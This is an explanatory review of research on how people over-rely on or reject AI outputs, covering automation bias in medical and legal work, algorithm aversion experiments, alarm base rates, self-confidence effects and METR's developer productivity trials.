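Checking an AI system's output becomes less worthwhile as the system gets more accurate. Suppose a loan officer takes ten minutes to check an AI-written summary of an application, and an undetected error takes 300 minutes to fix later. If one summary in ten contains an error, a check that always finds it saves 30 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. If only one in 100 does, the check saves an average of three minutes but still takes ten. It is then sensible for the officer to stop checking, at least if the bank bears all the consequences of an error, but the customer often bears some of them. Some applications may also have a much higher error rate than others, and checking those would still be worthwhile.

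People are also worse at finding rare things. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes that readers of medical scans miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes less common. The same may be true of people looking for rare AI errors.

The remaining errors may also be less obvious, because developers and automatic tests tend to remove conspicuous faults first. The programming experiment included silent faults of this kind. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of them, compared with 57.1% for advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

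These effects can cancel out the benefit of a better system, as in this hypothetical example:

| System and checking | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, careful checking | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Better system, equally careful checking | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Better system, relaxed checking | 20 | 40% | 12 |

The better system makes a fifth as many errors, but more errors get through than before if staff catch fewer than half of them. If checking drops by less than that, the organisation is still better off.

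### A trial with trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its wrong advice. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

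Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and calls the risk from plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap".

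Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians in this trial immune to flawed AI advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians.

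### Invented quotations in a court filing

In a letter to a US bankruptcy judge dated 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a leading New York law firm, apologised for an emergency motion that contained AI "hallucinations", which it defined as invented cases, misquotations and non-existent legal sources. The firm attached about three dozen corrections, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Several corrected apparently invented passages that the motion had attributed to real cases. Checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed these errors.

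Sullivan & Cromwell already had the safeguards that many organisations are now introducing. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked whether they did. In training, they learned to "trust nothing and verify everything", and written policy required them to check every AI-generated citation independently. According to the firm, the people who prepared the motion did not follow the policy. A separate citation review, required whether or not anyone had used AI, also missed the errors, along with other mistakes that seem to have been at least partly human. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the problems.

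The lawyers may have been short of time, because the company at the centre of the case filed for bankruptcy on 8 April and Sullivan & Cromwell filed the motion the next day. But the letter does not attribute the errors to haste, or explain whether the lawyers and reviewers were relying on one another. The case shows that a rule to verify everything can fail without anyone in the organisation noticing, even when it is backed by training and a second review.

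In 2023 a federal judge fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By April 2026, US judges had penalised lawyers in dozens of cases for failing to vet AI-assisted work properly, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026).

### Pressure and loss of skill

There is little direct evidence on time pressure. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". In their experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. Wright reports that people in Le and Kunz's experiments became more complacent when tasks were demanding or they had several to do at once. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people with less time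 stayed closer to an AI's initial suggestion.

Qazi and colleagues' trial cannot show whether time pressure leads people to accept wrong outputs, because both groups had 75 minutes. Its registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue and diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias, but these were assumptions behind the trial rather than results.

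Pressure to perform well doesn't necessarily make people check more carefully either. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus had no consistent effect.

Over time, people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to catch its errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of those they performed without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

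A newer trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
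|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was an improvement among inexperienced doctors while they used AI. After the AI was removed, their skill was not clearly better or worse than before they used it.

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian results therefore suggest that experienced doctors did not lose as much skill as the Polish estimate implies, though they may have lost some. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little for their own skills to suffer.

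### How common the problem is in ordinary use

Researchers plant many errors because a participant in a short experiment would otherwise see hardly any. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the advice was wrong in 30% of the later cases. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, it was wrong in half the cases given to the flawed-advice group. An ordinary workplace tool may be wrong far less often. If each wrong recommendation from a diagnostic system lowered physicians' scores by 28 points, the average loss would be 14 points when half the advice was wrong, but only about half a point when 2% was wrong.

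Planting many errors may also make participants suspicious, in which case the experiments would understate how readily people accept a rare error. The experiments show that people can be misled, but they don't measure how often this happens at work.

Some studies use errors the AI made by itself. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers picked 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure of its answer. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and on those, people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

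People can also give the same wrong answer as an AI without having seen it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, most of the matching wrong answers would probably have occurred anyway, because the cases were difficult for both doctors and the AI.

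Overall, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it. They could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in a real clinic. The research team also included someone from the company that makes the assistant.

Evidence from real breast screening is also more reassuring than the experiments with planted errors. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women reported by Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. The rate of cancers that came to light between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. That rate should have been higher with AI if it had led readers to overlook many cancers they would otherwise have found. Readers may still have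 missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, but any such losses did not outweigh the benefits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in China, which looked for signs of automation bias in doctors' notes and found none. Some patients first described their symptoms to a chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report before seeing the patient.

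If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes on patients who had used it should have differed from notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Yet 65% of the specialists called the chatbot useful for their decisions, so they had not ignored it. The trial did not test how they responded when the chatbot was wrong. They may have seen few wrong suggestions, since its output disagreed with their notes in fewer than 6% of cases, although many notes were blank.

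## Why people reject correct outputs

A loan officer who overrides an AI's correct recommendation to refuse a loan leaves the bank with a bad debt. Ibrahim and colleagues say such underreliance may occur because people overrate their own ability, hold the system's past errors against it, don't understand how it works or feel uneasy about automation in general. The best-known experiments study the effect of past errors.

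### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In three of them, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. They had eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

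In the first experiment, participants could earn a dollar for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. Some had already seen how the model did on 15 other students, some how they did themselves, some both and some neither.

The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a task about airline passenger numbers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's results and the human results, 83% saw the model do better, and they were also less likely to choose it.

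In research by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but their own larger mistakes had little effect on their confidence in themselves. The researchers compare this to a driver who shrugs off choosing a slow route but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In one airline experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it got only six. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. However, participants were choosing between the model and their own judgment, and people ranked only about two states exactly right. Seeing the model's errors made participants' estimates of its accuracy more realistic but led them to a worse choice.

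These participants also had to accept or reject the model for all cases at once. A loan officer usually decides case by case and can distrust a model on some applications while following it on others.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference, for advice from algorithms over advice from people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many people's guesses.

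Logg and colleagues measured "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If someone guesses 143 pounds, is given advice of 163 and changes their guess to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45.

| Task | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on the same advice from "other people" |
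|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting who someone would find attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm to other people and still rely on it too little. In one experiment, the algorithm combined estimates from 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt its answer outright. Instead, they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way toward it. People discount most advice to a similar degree. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found that people move between 32% and 48% of the way toward advice, depending on how good the adviser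 seems.

### Why the findings differ

Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model's results also tended to choose it, or were about evenly split. The two papers' findings are therefore consistent for people who have not yet seen an algorithm make an error. People may at first trust a new lending model more than its managers expect, then lose that trust after its first visible mistakes.

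People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study that had reported that patients always prefer a human. They found that patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred it. This seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people avoided a model even after seeing it outperform a human. The reason may be that a summary of a system's record shows how often it is wrong, while watching the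 errors one at a time makes each of them memorable.

People also judge AI differently from task to task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and otherwise preferred humans by 0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people relied more on algorithms, relative to other people's advice, as a task got harder, so difficulty may matter too.

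Experts seem harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source, and they were less accurate than the public when given algorithmic advice. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians, radiologists rated advice on X-rays lower when they thought it came from AI. Physicians with less expertise in the task showed no clear difference.

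Aversion also appears to be fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI, but the gap was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments. In an experiment, Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found that students trying to spot AI-generated news relied more on ChatGPT than on other students.

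The meta-analyses disagree about robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that people favour AI more when it takes the form of a physical robot, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. The two analyses drew on different studies, so neither gives a company much basis for predicting how its staff will react to a particular product.

A preference for humans is not always a mistake. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" only when the algorithm is recognisably better, while others apply it to any general disapproval of algorithms. Someone who wants a human therapist counts as averse under the broader definition, even if they have not rejected a correct output. Reluctance can also slow a decision without changing it. *Modeling the cognitive processes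 of accepting clinical decision support* found in an experiment that people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often.

### Physicians with access to GPT-4

A trial from late 2023 became a prominent example of people gaining little from a system that outperformed them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

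| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with normal resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The adjusted difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

Goh and colleagues had usable transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4, and all 22 had consulted it. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have asked it poor questions. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas 16 of the 25 physicians had never used the chatbot, had tried it only once or used it less than once a month. More frequent users seemed to gain more, but there were too few of them to be sure.

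The scores don't show whether a physician failed to get the right answer from GPT-4 or read it and rejected it. Only the second case is underreliance on a correct output. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check each transcript for the correct diagnosis and compare it with what the physician wrote. The 16-point gap may also exaggerate GPT-4's diagnostic advantage, because the scoring gave credit for written-out reasoning, which language models produce quickly and at length.

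Later results are mixed but more encouraging. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved decisions about patient care, and newer evidence that the gains may depend on training or on a workflow designed for collaboration, rather than on access to the model alone.

In their own trial, doctors did not have to write prompts. The assistant listened to each simulated consultation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. It ran on GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, and drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, but the doctors' diagnoses were more accurate. The gain in accuracy fits the idea that Goh and colleagues' physicians used GPT-4 poorly. However, the doctors in the newer trial had no other resources to consult, so the assistant had more room to improve their diagnoses.

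### Correct help that quiz teams turned down

A quiz tournament measured rejected help more directly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams alongside 16 AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer.

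The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI answer was right 59.4% of the time. The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking the right AI system whenever either was correct would have scored 77.6%, so the players must have correctly answered some questions that both systems got wrong.

When a team was wrong at first and an AI system had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. These rates need some caution because they cover 998 and 666 decisions, which add up to 1,664, but the paper reports a total of 1,440.

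Both rates are very low. By comparison, people in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues who saw advice without an explanation rejected about 70% of the correct advice that contradicted them. The quiz players had more expertise, watched the AI systems over many questions and often had no good answer of their own. When quiz teams had a wrong answer, they missed correct help 1.1% of the time if they were unsure of their answer and 16.9% of the time if they were confident in it.

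Teams were most likely to reject a correct AI answer when a second AI system supported their own wrong answer. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases, though there were only 31 cases. Gor and colleagues class this as underreliance, but the teams may also have relied too much on the AI system that agreed with them.

### When ignoring a system is reasonable

Many workplace systems look for rare problems, such as fraud or a dangerous drug interaction. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases contain a problem. A system flags 90% of the cases with a problem (90% sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged (90% specificity).

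| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms (8.3%) are right, so an employee who dismisses an alarm from this "90% accurate" system will usually be correct. Someone who ignored every alarm would be right in 990 of 1,000 cases, compared with 900 for the system, but would miss all ten problems.

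If only one alarm in 12 signals a real problem, investigating alarms is worthwhile when missing a problem would be more than 12 times as bad as having to do a check. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend an hour for every problem they find, which is worthwhile for a fatal drug interaction but not for a misspelt address.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common real problems are where an organisation uses the system. If 100 of the 1,000 cases contained a real problem, the same system would raise 90 true alarms and 90 false ones. With only 10 real problems, raising specificity to 99% would cut false alarms to about ten, and nearly half of all alarms would be right.

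Hospital software warns clinicians about prescriptions and patients' vital signs. Clinicians who see many warnings that turn out not to matter may start dismissing them without reading them, a habit known as alert fatigue. Each dismissal may be reasonable, but the habit also leads clinicians to dismiss the few warnings that matter, because they look like all the others, and most of the harm falls on the patient.

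A high override rate does not show whether this has happened. In the example, a clinician who dismissed every false alarm and acted on every true one would override 99 of 108 alarms, or 92%. One who dismissed 99 at random would have the same rate but miss about eight of the nine real problems the system had found. A low rate is equally hard to judge without knowing how often the system is right. In the quiz tournament, only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, which made sense because at least one of them was usually correct.

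### How trust falls after errors and what restores it

People often expect machines to be nearly perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, a 2025 study, describes how this expectation makes a single error look like proof that the whole system is inadequate. When a human makes an error, people are more likely to blame the circumstances.

A single error is usually weak evidence of how accurate a system is. Suppose a lending model is right 95% of the time, as its supplier claims. About 40% of loan officers would see at least one error in their first ten cases, and 92% would see one in their first 50. An officer who had expected no errors might give up on a model that was performing as promised. Some errors, such as an invented employer in an application summary, deserve more weight because they reveal a kind of failure that the officer had not known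 to look for.

The quiz teams reacted strongly to errors like this. In another part of the game, AI systems could answer without asking the players, but the players could mute them for the rest of the game. One AI system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the system's team immediately asked to mute it.

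Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI systems than they would have by leaving them on, but the timing was usually wrong. Most often teams were too slow to lose trust, muting too late in 73% of cases, after errors had already lost them points. In 18% of cases they muted too early, and so went without the AI's help for almost ten questions longer than they should have, on average, in a 20-question game.

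The players could still see a muted AI system's suggestions on the questions they answered together, so they could distrust its decisions about when to answer while continuing to use its knowledge. With practice, teams also got better at judging which of the two AI systems was right when they disagreed. The rate at which they picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Errors need not drive people away from AI for good if they keep seeing how it performs and soon learn which answers were right.

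Experience can still lead people to favor the worse option. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Suppose one lending model saves the bank $10 more than another in nine cases out of ten but loses $200 more in the tenth. Staff may come to prefer the first model because it usually does better, although it leaves the bank $11 worse off per case on average.

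Evidence that a system can improve may help restore trust. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought people learned from mistakes better than the model did. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a 2026 paper, cites later experiments in which showing that an algorithm could learn made people less averse to it. Giving people some control can also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly.

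These remedies can raise trust whether or not the system has become more trustworthy. After an error, a bank might tell its loan officers that the model learns from its mistakes, even though it changes only when the supplier releases a new version. Officers would have better grounds for trusting the model again if the bank showed them what caused the error, what the supplier changed and how the new version performed on similar applications.

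## How confidence in oneself changes the use of AI

In a 1994 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. So if two loan officers trust a lending model equally, the one who is more confident in judging borrowers may be less likely to follow it.

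Suppose a lending model is right in 80% of cases and four loan officers know this. Each must either decide every case alone or always follow the model.

| Officer's actual accuracy | Officer's estimate of it | Choice | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Decides alone | 90% |
| 90% | 70% | Follows the model | 80% |
| 70% | 90% | Decides alone | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | Follows the model | 80% |

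A skilled officer who lacks confidence loses ten percentage points by relying on the model too much, and an overconfident, weaker officer loses just as much by relying on it too little.

Misjudging the model can do the same harm. An officer who is right 70% of the time, and knows it, will decide alone if they think the model is right only 60% of the time. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If that officer believed they were right 90% of the time and the model 95%, they would follow the model, which is the better choice. Small misjudgements change the choice only when the person and the model are about equally accurate, and then the wrong choice reduces accuracy only slightly.

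### Do overconfident people ignore good advice?

*Knowing About Knowing*, the 2023 experiment with logic questions, tested whether people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. After the first six questions, each participant estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers then grouped participants by whether their estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

| Estimate | Final answers right | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | RAIR | RSR |
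|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer much less often and missed most of the correct advice. They were also poor at resisting wrong advice, as their low RSR indicates, so stubbornness alone does not explain their results.

The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the underreliance, because the researchers measured both on the same six questions. Suppose two people each expect to get four right. One accepts two pieces of correct advice and gets four, as expected. The other gets only two and counts as overconfident, but only because they rejected the same advice.

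Luck also affects who counts as overconfident. Someone who knows they get 60% of such questions right in the long run, but cannot tell which of their answers are right, would do best to estimate their score as four out of six. But they would get exactly four right only 31% of the time.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people each solved up to 16 visual puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with theirs (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

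Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 42% lower odds does not mean that the chance falls by 42 percentage points. If people with a confidence of 3 switched half the time, this result would imply that people switched about 37% of the time at a confidence of 4 and about 25% at 5.

This is measured behaviour, but the analysis was exploratory and the sample small. The researchers also did not vary confidence experimentally. People may feel confident because a puzzle is easy for them, in which case keeping their answer is sensible. Still, many participants were probably overconfident. Before seeing the AI's answers, participants were right only 37.0% of the time, although their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. Seeing those answers raised their accuracy only to 49.8%, even though the screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

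### How advice changes confidence

Advice from an AI system may also change people's confidence in their own ability. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied this in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, using two experiments where people planned events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. In the first, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4, and they asked for it for 81% of events.

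People whose confidence in their own planning was one standard deviation higher had about 81% lower odds of asking the AI. When confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, the odds were about five times as high. These effects are almost equally strong in opposite directions, which fits Lee and Moray's idea that people compare these two kinds of confidence.

An earlier study of people receiving chess moves from an AI found that self-confidence mattered more than confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues suggest this was because the chess system gave no reasons for its moves, so players had little basis for judging it.

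In their second experiment, the researchers randomly decided which of 300 people would receive advice. They conclude that advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The evidence is clear for confidence in the AI, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher after the task among people who had received advice.

The evidence for self-confidence is weaker. After the task, average self-confidence was practically the same with and without advice. But people's confidence before the task predicted their confidence afterwards less strongly if they had received advice. This suggests that advice raised the confidence of people who started with little, but did little or nothing for the confidence of those who started with a lot. Neither effect carried over to a later event that everyone planned without advice.

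The two experiments also had different results on whether advice harms calibration. The researchers used GPT-4 to score how complete each plan was, then checked whether more self-confident people wrote more complete plans. In the first experiment, among people who chose to see the advice, those with more self-confidence wrote slightly less complete plans. In the second, more confident people wrote more complete plans whether or not they received advice.

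A likely reason is that people who felt unsure of themselves in the first experiment copied more of the AI's plan. The plan was very detailed, so copying it raised their scores above those of confident people who wrote more themselves. In that experiment, 53% of plans written with advice closely resembled the AI's, compared with 25% in the second. The researchers had also removed more steps from the AI's plans in the second experiment, so copying raised scores less. The first result may therefore reflect who copied the AI, rather than its advice making people worse at judging their own work.

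Participants in these experiments rated their confidence but did not predict their scores, so the results cannot show whether they were overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues that compared people's estimated and actual scores. People solving logic problems scored about 3 points higher with a language model but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Without AI, weaker performers usually overestimate themselves the most. With AI, that difference shrank or disappeared, so people who were good at the task were overconfident too.

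Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants saw an explanation after the AI's answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve.

### Self-confidence and checking at work

Self-confidence may help employees check AI output. For a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers who used it at least weekly. According to Koch, workers with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported putting in more.

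These are self-reports, and workers who are sure of their ability may simply remember being more careful. The causation could also run the other way, since regularly catching errors may make someone more confident.

The event-planning experiments provide some behavioural evidence. The researchers secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans. In the second experiment, people who received these plans included 17.9% of the removed steps in their own, compared with 24.7% for people who received no advice. More self-confident people included more of the removed steps, but this was true with or without advice, so they may have been better at planning rather than more careful about checking the AI's plans.

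The survey and the logic experiment seem to conflict, since self-confidence helped people check AI output in the survey but led them to ignore good advice in the experiment. The effect may depend on whether the confidence is justified. A loan officer who knows a lot about small businesses can find errors in an AI-written summary, while one who only feels knowledgeable may replace correct statements with wrong ones. Koch argues that self-confidence is harmful when it comes from the polish of AI-assisted work rather than from real feedback on a person's ability. No experiment has yet tested that whole argument.

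### Developers who thought AI made them faster

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, even after using it for many hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

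| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more (confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but developers believed it took 80. The developers timed each task themselves, so the measured effect also depends partly on self-reports, but the researchers could check many of the logged times against screen recordings.

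The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly informative, with correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, but the developers misjudged the difference AI made. That difference is hard to notice in ordinary work because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

Overestimating AI's benefits may have led the developers to use it too much. They could choose not to use it, but in the recordings the researchers analysed, they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown, along with unreliable output and the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

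The slowdown estimate is now out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Either result could be due to chance.

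The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some developers worked on other things while AI agents ran, so their recorded times were unreliable too.

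Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI sped up work by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save substantial time, compared with 6% overall.

People's own estimates are still much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard their project doesn't really need.

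METR has reasons to doubt these answers. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

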